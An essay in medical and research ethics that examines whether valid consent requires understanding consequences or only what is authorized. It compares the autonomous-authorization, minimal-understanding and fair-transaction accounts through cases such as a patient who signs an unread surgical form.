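# Whether valid consent requires grasping consequences or only what is being authorized

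## What consent does and what it might require a person to know

Consent permits another person to do something that would otherwise wrong the person giving it. Patients consent to operations, volunteers to drug trials, and owners to a friend's use of the car. Medicine came to require consent fairly recently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes an ancient Hippocratic text that advises the physician to "conceal most things from the patient". The rule that the patient decides replaced "doctor knows best" only in the course of the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi medical experiments, made the subject's voluntary consent essential to research. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers now speak of *informed* consent, but they disagree about what "informed" requires.

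Suppose a patient, Ellen, is about to have surgery. She receives a consent form and has a fair chance to read it, but she signs it without reading it. Does the surgeon have valid consent to operate?

Ellen's consent is hard to judge. She is an adult, nobody hid anything from her, and she could have learned whatever the form contained. But if she cannot name a single risk of the operation, it is odd to call her consent informed. Her case raises the general question of whether a person who consents must grasp the likely consequences of what they allow, or only what they are allowing. The same question arises when people approve an AI system's plan that they cannot understand.

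### A release from a duty

A surgeon who opens the abdomen of an unwilling patient commits battery, the legal wrong of touching someone's body without permission. If the patient has consented, the same incision is ordinary surgery, because the patient has released the surgeon from the duty not to cut.

Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) defines valid consent as consent that succeeds in releasing someone from a duty. Millum and Bromwich's *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018) defines it in terms of rights. If a person P has a right against an action φ, then an act A by P is valid consent to φ if and only if P waives that right by doing A. Ellen's right that the surgeon not cut her is the same relation as the surgeon's duty to Ellen not to cut, so the two definitions pick out the same acts. Below, the *consent-giver* is the person who gives the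 permission, and the *consent-receiver* is the person or body that asks for it and acts on it.

Hurd, in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), compared the power of consent to magic, since a nod is enough to make an obligation disappear. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, quotes Hurd's remark that consent turns "a battery into a handshake". In the abstract of a newer article, reprinted by LexBlog (2026), Simons writes that in tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, actual consent removes the wrong and rules out liability. Simons also traces part of the dispute over the content and scope of consent to a failure to distinguish between legal categories of consent.

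Consent permits a particular person to do a particular thing. A patient who agrees to have a doctor draw blood permits that doctor to put a needle into their arm, but does not permit anyone else to do it, or permit the doctor to hug them. Because consent is this specific, one natural view is that the person giving it must know which duty they are releasing someone from, and perhaps nothing more.

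Criminal lawyers often use "consent" to mean only valid consent, so where a bioethicist would say that a patient's consent was invalid, a criminal lawyer may say that there was no consent. Philosophers also disagree about what consenting consists in. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) describes the debate. Some hold that a private mental act of waiving one's claim is enough, while others hold that one must also communicate it, or at least try to. This dispute does not affect Ellen's case, since she both meant to agree and signed.

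### Validity, permission, good decisions and responsibility

Someone who asks whether it was all right to operate on Ellen might be asking whether her consent was valid, whether the surgeon acted permissibly, whether Ellen decided well, or who is responsible for a bad result. People often confuse these questions, and this causes a good deal of disagreement about consent.

An act can be wrong despite valid consent, or permissible without it. Renzo imagines borrowing a car, with the owner's consent, for a trip that is not especially important. If the loan leaves the owner's family in serious difficulty, taking the car may still be wrong all things considered, even though the owner has waived the right that taking it without permission would violate. Millum and Bromwich discuss a case from Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer in which a neighbor asks to borrow a lawn blower. The owner, who would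 never lend the blower, hears "lawn mower" and says yes. The neighbor does nothing wrong by taking the blower, but it is at least doubtful that the owner agreed to lend it.

Miller and Wertheimer conclude that what matters is whether the borrower is justified, however one describes the owner's "yes". Millum and Bromwich reply that validity still matters. Suppose the neighbor had asked to keep the blower for good. Once the mistake comes to light, the owner has a reason to ask for it back if the consent was invalid, but not if it was valid. The reply seems right, and it also applies to Ellen. A surgeon who reasonably believes that she read the form may be justified in operating, but that belief does not settle whether Ellen waived her right.

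Consent can be valid even when the decision is a bad one, as when people get tattoos they will hate. In a later article, *Informed Consent* (2021), Millum and Bromwich describe Billy, who has drug-resistant epilepsy and is about to join an early trial of a device that surgeons implant in the brain. While the doctor talks him through the procedures, Billy stares out of the window. He barely skims the form and asks nothing, but he does understand that surgeons will open his skull and put something inside. Millum and Bromwich think that his consent may well be valid, but that it may still be wrong to enroll him, because researchers and clinicians also have a duty to help people choose in line with their own values. This duty is weaker than the duty to obtain valid consent, but it grows with the stakes, which are high in brain surgery.

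The distinction is real, but it is also very convenient for Millum and Bromwich, because it lets them agree that something has gone wrong in Billy's case without agreeing that his consent failed. A reader who thinks the researchers would violate Billy's right over his own body, and not merely neglect a duty of care, will want an argument that the fault lies only in neglecting that duty.

Responsibility is the hardest of these matters to keep separate. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 history and theory of informed consent, Faden and Beauchamp define authorizing something as assuming some responsibility for it while giving another person the authority to carry it out. Millum and Bromwich separate responsibility from authorization. They note that a person can be to blame for giving a defective consent, and it can still be impermissible to act on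 that consent. So Ellen might be at fault for not reading the form and still not have waived her right.

Dougherty nonetheless thinks that fault can affect whether consent is valid. Under what Dougherty calls the Voluntary Ignorance Principle, consent can be valid even if the consent-giver chooses not to learn some facts that the consent-receiver has a duty to disclose. For example, someone who ticks a box to accept unread terms and conditions cannot later complain of ignorance if the terms were of reasonable length. How far the principle helps Ellen's surgeon depends on which facts it covers.

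### Telling and grasping

The *disclosure requirement* is what the consent-receiver must tell the consent-giver for the consent to be valid, and the *understanding requirement* is what the consent-giver must grasp. On what Millum and Bromwich call the standard view, the two have the same content: the doctor has to tell the patient certain things because the patient has to understand them. International research guidelines follow this view. Those of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences list 26 items of information to provide in every case, and make the researcher responsible for ensuring that the participant has adequately understood them.

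Disclosure and understanding are distinct, since a patient can understand something without being told it. Faden and Beauchamp give the example of a physician who already knows all about a procedure and could give well-informed consent to undergo it "without any disclosure whatever". Millum and Bromwich add that any patient must understand that signing the form counts as consenting, though in most places no one needs to say so.

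Far more often, people hear information but do not understand it. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials, in which 29 percent wrongly agreed that the trial treatment had been proven the best for their cancer and another 40 percent were unsure. About 64 percent did not recognize that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard care. If valid consent requires understanding such facts, a large share of medical research proceeds without valid consent.

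Few people who work in research ethics act as though they believe that. In another study that Millum and Bromwich report, Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked a panel of experts to agree on what people must understand before they can validly consent to give samples to a biobank. A third of potential participants failed to grasp all of it, even after a review and a second test. Many panel members then wavered, and on several items more than 30 percent of them were unwilling to turn away people who had not understood. Some experts guessed that they had been confusing what researchers ought to disclose with what participants ought to understand. But they may instead have been reluctant to accept a conclusion with unwelcome consequences, so their wavering is only weak evidence against a demanding standard.

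American law heavily emphasizes what physicians tell patients, which courts can check. Faden and Beauchamp described the legal doctrine of informed consent as primarily a law of disclosure. Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that the law should put less weight on technical disclosure and that the physician's duty should include making sure the patient understands the risks, benefits and alternatives. Under such a rule, Ellen's surgeon would have to do more than hand her the form.

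Dougherty also distinguishes between having a duty to disclose something and needing to disclose it for consent to be valid. Suppose a political candidate hides a donation that the law says candidates must declare, and a neighbor who would have refused to host anyone with that donor's money invites the candidate to dinner. The candidate has done wrong but is not trespassing, because the duty to declare donations protects the public's interest in knowing who pays its politicians, not the neighbor's interest in choosing guests. In Dougherty's view, a failure to disclose undermines consent only when the duty exists at least partly to help the consent-giver decide and the failure explains why they said yes.

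### Description and context

"Understanding" can also mean two things. In a lumbar puncture, a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back and draws out spinal fluid. A patient who knows the doctor will do this has *description understanding*, a basic grasp of the action. A patient with *context understanding* also knows why the doctor wants the fluid, what the test might reveal, what other tests there are, and that the procedure can cause a bad headache. Millum and Bromwich report that up to a third of patients get one.

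Context understanding can be approximate. Nobody could state the size and probability of every possible harm, so a standard that required this would make valid consent impossible. Millum and Bromwich suggest reading the research guidelines charitably, as requiring a rough idea of how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are.

Ellen is a useful test because she could easily have description understanding without context understanding. Suppose she knows which operation she is having and that signing allows it. The form she did not read would then have added mostly context.

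### Who requires what

Dougherty sorts the main positions by what each requires for valid consent. Faden and Beauchamp define informed consent as an intentional authorization that a person gives with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. On their view, it does not matter where the understanding comes from. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), treat consent as successful communication, so the consent-receiver must convey the relevant facts and the consent-giver must receive them. Gopal Sreenivasan, like Millum and Bromwich, requires full disclosure but only minimal understanding. For Millum and Bromwich, minimal understanding means that consent-givers know that they are consenting, how to give or refuse consent, and what they are permitting. Dougherty's own position combines elements of these views.

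| Position | Must the consent-receiver disclose? | Must the consent-giver grasp the description? | Must the consent-giver grasp the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | No, if the consent-giver knows the facts from elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Manson and O'Neill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sreenivasan; Millum and Bromwich | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dougherty | Yes, what one can reasonably expect the consent-receiver to share to help the decision | Yes, tentatively | Yes, for major risks, benefits and alternatives |

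Dougherty's overview omits the view of Miller and Wertheimer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think consent is valid if the consent-receiver has treated the consent-giver fairly.

For Faden and Beauchamp, Ellen's signature is not an autonomous authorization, however good the form was, unless she learned about the operation in some other way. For Manson and O'Neill, the surgeon did not succeed in communicating with her. Millum and Bromwich can accept her consent as valid if she knew what she was permitting and that she could refuse, though they may still want the surgeon to talk with her before operating.

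Dougherty is harder to place. In one of Dougherty's examples, officials have dug up hazardous waste to move it and have put up a sign explaining the risks. A pedestrian reads only the word "Warning" before taking a shortcut across the site, and cannot blame the officials for the pedestrian's own ignorance of the risks. Ellen's case seems similar. Yet Dougherty also holds that valid consent requires understanding the major risks and the alternatives, and that people who receive consent cannot appeal to it if they know it was given only because that understanding was missing. Ellen's consent is still valid if she skipped a list of minor side effects, but her signature does not seem to be enough if she has no idea that the operation could kill her and the surgeon can see that she would refuse if she knew.

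## Autonomous authorization: consent with substantial understanding

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of "informed consent". In the first sense, it is an autonomous authorization, a permission that a patient or research subject gives based on their own understanding and free of other people's control. In the second, which they call *effective consent*, it is whatever a hospital, court or regulator counts as consent under its rules. A patient who signs a form without reading it may therefore give effective consent without giving an autonomous authorization.

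A person gives informed consent in the first sense if they intentionally authorize a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Intention, understanding and freedom from control make an act substantially autonomous. But a patient can meet these three conditions and still say no, which Faden and Beauchamp call an informed refusal, so consent also requires authorization.

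Other writers had defined informed consent by five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. Faden and Beauchamp think this definition owes too much to malpractice law, which mainly concerns doctors' duties. In *Planned Parenthood of Central Missouri v. Danforth* (1976), the US Supreme Court accepted that "informed consent" meant telling the patient what would be done and what would follow from it. Faden and Beauchamp object that this describes the doctor's duty and leaves out what the patient does.

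### Carol and Martie

Faden and Beauchamp use an example to show that consent can satisfy one of the two senses without satisfying the other. Carol and Martie are nineteen-year-old identical twins. Martie has had only one kidney since birth, and after a car accident she urgently needs a transplant. Carol has long expected to face this choice. She discusses it in detail with the transplant team and with friends, then agrees to give Martie a kidney. Their parents, who were in Nepal at the time, sue because in their state nobody under twenty-one can legally consent to surgery.

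Carol authorized the operation autonomously, but her consent was not effective. Consent can also be effective without autonomous authorization. Under a North Carolina statute that Faden and Beauchamp describe, a signed form counts as consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not. Even if nobody told the patient anything, the consent counts if a reasonable person would have agreed once informed. Ellen's signature could well be effective under such a law.

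Valid consent, which releases someone from a duty, can differ from effective consent. The statute determines whether the surgeon is legally liable, but not whether Ellen gave up her moral right not to be cut. Carol seems to have released the surgeons from their moral duty not to take her kidney, whatever the state's age limit. Autonomous authorization is therefore the more promising account of valid consent.

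Faden and Beauchamp also judge institutional rules by the standard of autonomous authorization. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorizations, rejects the consent of fewer people who have given one, and accepts the consent of fewer people who have not. They do not think anyone can name a percentage of autonomous authorizations that would make a set of rules acceptable. Costs and patients' welfare can justify looser rules, but whoever defends looser rules bears the burden of proof.

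### Authorizing and going along

A patient can agree to treatment without authorizing it. Faden and Beauchamp imagine John, who goes along with a treatment plan because the doctor has ordered it. They compare John to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it. To authorize the plan, John would have to use his own authority and understand that he was doing so.

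Many people do not seem to think of consent in this way. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements*, report a 1982 survey in which Louis Harris and Associates asked American physicians what "informed consent" meant to them. Only 26 percent said it had something to do with the patient giving permission, consenting or agreeing. When Harris asked the public the same question, 21 percent said they had no understanding of the term, and one of the most common answers was that patients let the doctor do whatever the doctor thinks best.

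People mostly answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, so the physicians who talked about giving information may have known that the patient also has to agree. In the public's answer, someone who lets the doctor do what seems best may be submitting, like John, or may have deliberately chosen to leave the decision to the doctor.

### From full to substantial understanding

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) base their theory of autonomous action on the view that a person fully understands an action if they grasp both its nature and its foreseeable consequences. Beauchamp kept this view in later work with James Childress. Walker (2014), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, quotes their condition that people have relevant beliefs about "the nature and consequences of their actions". So the autonomous authorization account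 requires some grasp of consequences, and the dispute is about how much.

Faden and Beauchamp require only *substantial* understanding. Beauchamp and Childress defend this in *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. An act is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and people rarely have either in full. A theory that demanded full understanding would therefore count almost no actions as autonomous. Beauchamp and Childress place the cutoff between full understanding and none, and say it should depend on the kind of decision, such as whether to have surgery, which university to attend or whom to hire.

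Beauchamp and Childress designed their theory to fit the premise that the everyday choices of competent people are autonomous. This makes the account workable but hard to test. If a critic finds that ordinary patients fall below the cutoff for substantial understanding, a defender can always answer that the cutoff must be lower.

Beauchamp and Faden hold that a patient has to understand only the *material* risks, those that a reasonable patient would need to know about to choose among the alternatives. Millum and Bromwich attribute a somewhat different test to Faden and Beauchamp's 1986 book, in which people must understand whatever they would consider relevant to their decision. The two tests can give different results. A small risk of hoarseness after throat surgery matters very much to a singer, even though it may not matter to a reasonable patient.

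The personal test suits a theory of autonomy better, since the theory is supposed to protect the singer's own decision. But the test requires very little understanding from some patients. If all that matters to Ellen is that her surgeon recommends the operation, she already understands everything she considers relevant.

### Authorizing the doctor instead of the procedure

According to Faden and Beauchamp, a person can authorize narrowly, permitting one carefully described procedure, or broadly, permitting someone to act within general guidelines. They add that, in an uncommon case, a patient could autonomously authorize a physician to make *all* treatment decisions, and that this would be informed consent.

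Beauchamp and Childress apply a similar idea to a patient who, like Ellen, signs a form without reading or understanding it. In *Respect for Autonomy* they write that, depending on the context, the patient may have trusted the physician and so autonomously authorized the physician to proceed. But the patient has not autonomously authorized the procedure, because they lack material information about it.

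Authorizing her surgeon in this broad way cannot require Ellen to know the risks of every treatment the surgeon might choose, because nobody knows yet which treatments those will be. If we apply Faden and Beauchamp's definition to the act of handing over the decision, she must understand the nature and foreseeable consequences of that act, which an adult can do in a minute. Its nature is that the surgeon will now make choices that would otherwise be hers, and its foreseeable consequences include the surgeon choosing something dangerous or irreversible that she would have refused.

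On this account, Ellen cannot autonomously authorize the operation until she learns about its main risks. Yet she can autonomously authorize the surgeon to decide whether to operate, and then have the same operation while knowing no more about it. If understanding the risks is so important, it is odd that she can do without it by giving up more control.

A defender of the account can reply that if Ellen hands over the decision, she knowingly chooses to rely on someone else's judgment, as people do with lawyers and accountants. If she signs because the form looks like a formality, she has neither chosen to rely on anyone nor considered the operation. This is a good reply, but it makes the validity of her consent depend on which of these she did, and her signature does not show that.

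Even a broad authorization requires some idea of how broad it is. Beauchamp and Childress discuss teaching hospitals that have let medical students practice pelvic examinations on women under anesthesia. Some program directors defended this by citing the general consent patients give when they enter a teaching hospital. Beauchamp and Childress consider it debatable whether general consent is enough and prefer specific consent. A woman who agreed to let students take part in her care did give a broad authorization, but if it never occurred to her that this might include a pelvic examination while she was unconscious, it is hard to believe that she understood what she was authorizing.

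Many people would rather leave medical decisions to others. *Respect for Autonomy* describes a study by UCLA researchers of 800 people aged 65 or over, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Only 28 percent of the Korean Americans and 41 percent of the Mexican Americans thought the patient should decide about life support, and both groups tended to want the family to decide. Among African Americans and European Americans, at least 60 percent thought the patient should. Beauchamp and Childress see no conflict between leaving decisions to others and autonomy. They think patients have a right to choose but no duty to, and that doctors should ask each patient how much they want to know and decide.

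### The argument from autonomy

The case for requiring people to understand consequences has three premises:

1. Valid consent is an exercise of autonomy.
2. An act is autonomous only if the person substantially understands it.
3. Substantially understanding an act includes understanding its foreseeable consequences.

If all three are true, nobody can validly consent to an operation without a substantial grasp of what is likely to follow from it.

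Beauchamp (2017) defends something close to the first premise in *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent*, holding that the principle of respect for autonomy both demands and justifies the duty to obtain informed consent. Beauchamp was responding to an article that listed seven functions of consent in research, including promoting trust and satisfying regulators, but left out respect for autonomy. Beauchamp replies that several of these functions, such as giving participants control, are arguably ways of protecting autonomy.

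Beauchamp may well be right about what consent is for, but that doesn't show that every valid consent is an autonomous act, as the premise requires. Elections exist so that citizens can govern themselves, yet the vote of someone who knows nothing about the candidates counts as much as anyone else's. Consent could work the same way. The power to permit or refuse might serve people's autonomy because it is theirs to use, even when they use it carelessly. Faden and Beauchamp already accept that effective consent need not be autonomous. They would need a further argument to show that a person cannot release someone from a moral duty without acting autonomously.

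### Seamus and the raccoons

In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor (2024) disputes the second premise. Taylor quotes Faden and Beauchamp's claim that an act is less than fully autonomous to the extent that it rests on false beliefs about relevant matters. Taylor argues instead that neither false belief nor ignorance makes a person less autonomous.

Taylor admits that the claim is plausible, and illustrates it with an example of Dougherty's. Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis that once belonged to Stalin. Courtney is unwilling to store anything that belonged to a dictator. If Candace knows this and hides the skis' history, Courtney does not seem to agree autonomously. Now suppose that Candace does not know the history either. Courtney's state of mind is the same in both cases, which may suggest that she still does not agree autonomously, and that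 her ignorance is the reason.

Taylor's counterexample is Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, knows raccoons only from Disney cartoons, and believes they are about the size of chipmunks. When he first meets ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monstrous ones. Seamus would not have called if he had known how big raccoons are, but he made the decision himself. Taylor takes autonomy to be self-direction, so whether Seamus acted autonomously has to depend on facts about Seamus. Taylor concludes that the falsity of his belief, which depends on facts about raccoons, cannot have made him less autonomous.

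Deception does seem to take away autonomy. Taylor compares three physicians, each with a patient who will not take any drug that has sexual side effects. The first physician lies about the side effects to get the patient to take the drug. The second sincerely believes there are none. The third knows about them but is too lazy to correct an incomplete list that someone else compiled, and would answer honestly if asked. All three patients end up with the same false belief. In Taylor's view, only the first patient loses any autonomy, because only the first physician set out to control the patient's decision.

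Taylor also argues that the second premise would make autonomy far too rare. Suppose someone agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack, whom they would have preferred, is available, or pays for a brand-name drug without knowing that their insurance covers an identical generic. In each case they lack a fact that would have changed their decision, but it would be strange to say they did not decide autonomously.

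Taylor still thinks doctors should inform patients, because ignorance can undermine *consent*. A woman believes on religious grounds that nobody should ever intentionally break human skin. She agrees to a lung biopsy, thinking it involves only a tube down her throat, but the doctors cut her open. She directed herself throughout, but she did not consent to the incision. Similarly, someone who says the wrong words at a wedding may have tried autonomously to marry and still not be married. For Taylor, consent fails if the person is ignorant of a feature of the event that would have led them to refuse, but not if they are only ignorant of a better alternative.

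The argument about the raccoons seems hasty. Whether Seamus's belief is false depends on raccoons, but it also depends on what he believes, just as whether he knows the way home depends on both him and the roads. Taylor accepts that a physician's intention to deceive can reduce the patient's autonomy, because the intention is about the patient's beliefs. It is unclear why the falsity of those beliefs is any less about the patient. Faden and Beauchamp could also grant that Seamus directs himself, but say that they use "autonomous" in a more demanding sense that includes knowing what one is doing. The disagreement would then be largely about what "autonomous" means, since both sides think the woman did not give informed consent to the biopsy.

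The generic drug case is more of a problem for Faden and Beauchamp. A fact that would have changed someone's decision is surely material to it, so on their account the buyer seems to lack substantial understanding. They could lower the cutoff so that the buyer meets it, but then a patient could give informed consent without knowing a fact that would have changed their decision.

Taylor's own view strangely makes Ellen's consent depend on what she would have done had she known that the operation could kill her. She consented if she would have gone ahead anyway but not if she would have refused, even though her understanding is the same in both cases. The surgeon cannot tell from her signature which she would have done, and so has a good practical reason to tell her about the risk. But on this view, ignorance of a consequence undermines consent only if knowing about it would have changed the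 person's decision, so consent does not require understanding consequences as such.

### Do people have to understand consequences?

The third premise brings in consequences, and Beauchamp and Childress's own examples count against it. In *Respect for Autonomy* they reject theories on which people act autonomously only if they reflect on and endorse their desires, partly because such theories would make the choice of snacks in a grocery store nonautonomous. They also give diet as an area in which people choose with substantial autonomy. Most people could not say with any confidence how their diet will affect their arteries over thirty years. If they still choose autonomously, then a person can have substantial understanding without grasping even serious and foreseeable consequences.

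The obvious response, that consent to surgery requires more understanding than consent to lunch, resembles a view about competence that Beauchamp and Childress reject. Competence is the ability to make a decision, and some philosophers, such as Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, think that riskier decisions require more of it. Beauchamp and Childress say that a more complex decision takes more ability but a riskier one does not, and that higher risk is only a reason to ask for better evidence that the person is competent. If risk does not raise the amount of ability a person needs, it is unclear why it would raise the amount of understanding.

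They could answer that a serious risk is another important fact to understand. Surgery can kill, so a patient has more to understand than someone ordering lunch. This seems right, but it weakens the premise. A person then has to understand whatever is important to the decision, which may or may not be a consequence. For the woman who had the biopsy, the decisive fact was the incision, which was part of what she was agreeing to. A patient who cares only about surviving may be able to ignore minor side effects, even foreseeable ones.

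### How much patients and participants understand

A requirement to understand only important facts is still demanding, because many people do not understand them. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey by Joffe and colleagues (2001) of American patients in a range of cancer trials. At most 31 percent of them rejected the false statement that researchers had already proven the trial treatment to be the best for their type of cancer. Millum and Bromwich also cite reviews from 2008 and 2012, and conclude that large numbers of even well-educated participants cannot pick out key facts about their trials in simple multiple-choice questions.

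These results do not directly show how many people lacked substantial understanding. The patients answered after joining their trials, so some may have understood the facts when they joined and later forgotten them. Being unsure whether a treatment is the best is also different from believing that it is, and may be reasonable for someone in a trial. The 29 percent who did believe it are more troubling. They were wrong about the very thing the trial was meant to find out, and many may have joined because of that mistake.

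A multidisciplinary expert panel had tried to specify in advance what people must understand to give valid consent to biobank research, counting a fact as necessary if at least 70 percent of members agreed. In a study published in 2019, Beskow and Weinfurt interviewed the panelists after they had learned how many potential participants failed to understand these facts. Many panelists could not reconcile their views about informed consent with their sense that it would be ethical to enroll these people anyway.

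The panel members faced a dilemma: either researchers enroll many people without valid consent, which most ethicists regard as a grave wrong, or the standard for valid consent is too high. Millum and Bromwich point out that anyone who really believed that many people are enrolled without valid consent should want new research to stop until researchers can test participants and exclude those who do not understand.

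### Beauchamp's defense

In 1986, Faden and Beauchamp wrote *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* partly to reject the view that nobody can ever obtain "true" informed consent. Because they require substantial rather than full understanding, they think that many medical and research settings permit informed consent, and that professionals in many of those settings already obtain it.

Beauchamp and Faden say that a signed form is not always informed consent, and that many of the agreements doctors and researchers call informed consent do not deserve the name. Informed consent would be impossible if it required complete understanding, and morally worthless if it required only a signature. So they partly accept the first side of the dilemma. If a patient joined a trial believing that researchers had already proven the treatment to be the best, Beauchamp and Faden can say that the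 patient did not give informed consent and that the researchers should have explained the trial better.

Defenders of autonomous authorization can also appeal to effective consent, which is consent that meets an institution's rules. Institutions have to weigh the time it takes to educate one patient against the needs of other patients, so their rules may reasonably accept consent from some people who have not understood enough. This explains why hospitals and review boards do not test everyone. But it does not help much with the moral question, because if only an autonomous authorization can release the researcher from the duty not to touch someone, then a participant whose consent met the hospital's rules but who misunderstood the trial has not released the researcher. Miller and Wertheimer, in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, add that under this account investigators lack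 fair notice of when they have valid consent.

Faden and Beauchamp could accept that researchers sometimes wrong participants without being to blame, and treat poor understanding as a reason to communicate better. That position would be consistent, and it is attractive where better explanations work. But they do not always work, as the potential biobank participants who failed even the second test show. If the items they missed are necessary for valid consent, researchers would have to turn them away, including those who were eager to take part and had little to lose.

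## Fair transaction and waiver: consent without full understanding

Under the fair transaction account, the biobank volunteers who failed the second test but still wanted to take part could give valid consent. The account holds that consent is valid when the consent-receiver has treated the consent-giver fairly in obtaining it, even if the consent-giver lacked substantial understanding. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer proposed it in a 2010 chapter, *Preface to a Theory of Consent Transactions*, and applied it to medical research in their 2011 article on the fair transaction model. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill also depart from autonomous authorization, but they start from the idea that consent sets aside a particular protection for a particular purpose.

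### Two parties with interests

Faden and Beauchamp judge whether a person gave informed consent by that person's intentions, understanding and freedom. Miller and Wertheimer object that consent involves two parties. A researcher cannot see into a volunteer's mind and needs to know when it is permissible to go ahead. The volunteer needs protection, but also has an interest in being able to make agreements. So Miller and Wertheimer think whether a "yes" makes it permissible to proceed depends mostly on the circumstances of the choice and on how the person receiving consent behaved.

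The 2010 chapter argues for this with short cases, and Kaaya (2025) uses several of them in *The Ethics of Informed Consent in Open Science* to defend the account. In one, the chair of a university department says that a candidate will get the job unless someone objects. A member of the department is daydreaming and says nothing, and the chair takes the silence as agreement. In another, a woman with breast cancer interrupts her doctor's explanation of the options and tells the doctor to do whatever seems best. In a third, a man has to choose between surgery and death, and chooses surgery. Kaaya argues that none of them meets Faden and Beauchamp's conditions, because the daydreamer lacks intention, the woman lacks understanding and the man lacks freedom. Yet it seems permissible to go ahead in all three cases.

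These cases are weaker objections to Faden and Beauchamp's account than Kaaya thinks. Faden and Beauchamp allow a patient to hand all treatment decisions to a physician, so they can say that the woman with breast cancer authorized her doctor to choose. Their third condition is about control by other people, and the man lacks a good alternative because of his illness, not his doctor.

The daydreamer did not intend to authorize anything, but the chair may not have needed authorization. If the chair had the power to make the appointment and was only inviting objections, the daydreamer missed a chance to object, which is different from consenting. Suppose instead that a nurse tells a waiting room that she will take blood from anyone who doesn't object. A patient who was daydreaming has not consented to having blood taken.

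### Two depression trials

The 2011 article has better examples. It concerns the *therapeutic misconception*, in which people who join a trial mistake research for ordinary treatment. For instance, they may think a doctor will choose the drug that suits them, when the trial assigns drugs at random. PRIM&R, an American association for people who work in research ethics, describes the two trials that Miller and Wertheimer compare.

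The first trial compares two standard treatments for depression that doctors expect to have similar risks and benefits. The investigators explain clearly that chance will decide who gets which treatment, but some participants still believe that the doctor will pick the better one for them. Miller and Wertheimer think these participants' consent is valid because the participants chose to join after receiving adequate information, they can expect to do about as well as in ordinary care, and overruling their choice would be disrespectful.

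The second trial compares an experimental antidepressant with a placebo. The risks and benefits of the new drug are much less certain, and some participants will get no active treatment. A participant who thinks the doctor is choosing what is best for them has missed the main disadvantage of taking part. Here Miller and Wertheimer say that the misconception does invalidate consent.

Miller and Wertheimer use this comparison to criticize autonomous authorization. They argue that Faden and Beauchamp's conditions take too little account of how risky or beneficial the research is. Applied strictly, the conditions would keep people out of trials that would probably suit them, or at least do them no harm. They would also overburden investigators, who would have to test everyone's comprehension even when a mistake would have no bad consequences for the participant. Miller and Wertheimer still want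 investigators to explain the research in language people can follow and, in general, to enroll only people they are reasonably confident have understood. But they conclude that "autonomy is not the decisive consideration in the validity of consent".

*Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials*, a review of writing on trials that compare treatments under everyday conditions, found that most authors accept simplified consent, or even no consent, when the risk is low.

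PRIM&R's main objection is that people should know they are research subjects whatever the risk. A doctor tries to do what is best for the patient, while a trial follows a fixed protocol to produce generally useful knowledge. Someone could reasonably refuse to take part in a trial even if it were perfectly safe. Miller and Wertheimer can reply that fairness also requires decisions to fit people's preferences and values, so they would not want to enroll someone who objects to being experimented on. But investigators cannot know who objects unless they make sure people understand that they are joining an experiment.

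The objection also shows that, oddly, Miller and Wertheimer's account makes how much a person must understand depend on the consequences. In both trials, participants are wrong about what they are agreeing to, since they think a doctor will choose their treatment. Miller and Wertheimer excuse the mistake in the first trial because it is unlikely to cause harm, but not in the second, where it might. So if the consequences are harmless, a person can validly consent with a rather poor idea of what they are permitting. This is nearly the reverse of the minimal understanding view, on which people must always know what they are permitting but need not know what will come of it.

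### Releasing someone or excusing them

Kaaya reports Taylor's 2013 objection that Miller and Wertheimer do not have a theory of consent. On Taylor's view, they explain when it is reasonable to rely on what looks like consent, not whether someone has consented. Their changing use of "valid" leaves them open to this objection. In 2010 they reserved "valid consent" for consent that meets the autonomy conditions, and called consent "morally transformative" if it makes it permissible to act. In 2011 they called consent "valid" when the investigators have treated the subjects fairly.

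Kaaya keeps to the earlier usage and thinks the two accounts complement each other, with Faden and Beauchamp explaining what informed consent is and Miller and Wertheimer explaining when someone may act on it. Beauchamp and Childress grant that fairness is a reasonable test of whether an institution has met its own requirements, but they see no reason to replace autonomous authorization with it.

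Lynn Jansen, whose 2020 criticism Kaaya also discusses, separates fairness from valid consent with a case in which an investigator does nothing wrong but a transcription error in the consent documents prevents valid consent. The documents might, for example, list a one-in-ten risk of nerve damage as one in a thousand. A volunteer signs, takes the first dose and then learns the true figure. Miller and Wertheimer can say that giving the first dose was permissible and that giving a second without asking again would be unfair. But the volunteer seems entitled to more than a new consent form. They never agreed to a one-in-ten risk, and they could fairly say so while accepting that nobody was to blame. The investigator has a good excuse for giving the first dose, but having an excuse is different from being released from a duty.

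In another case, a researcher hides a trial's risks because he fears a volunteer will overestimate them and refuse. The volunteer has found out about the risks elsewhere without the researcher knowing, understands them and agrees to take part. Miller and Wertheimer use this case to show that autonomous authorization is not enough, since the researcher should not go ahead after trying to deceive the volunteer. Jansen uses much the same case to show that someone can give valid consent to an investigator who has behaved badly.

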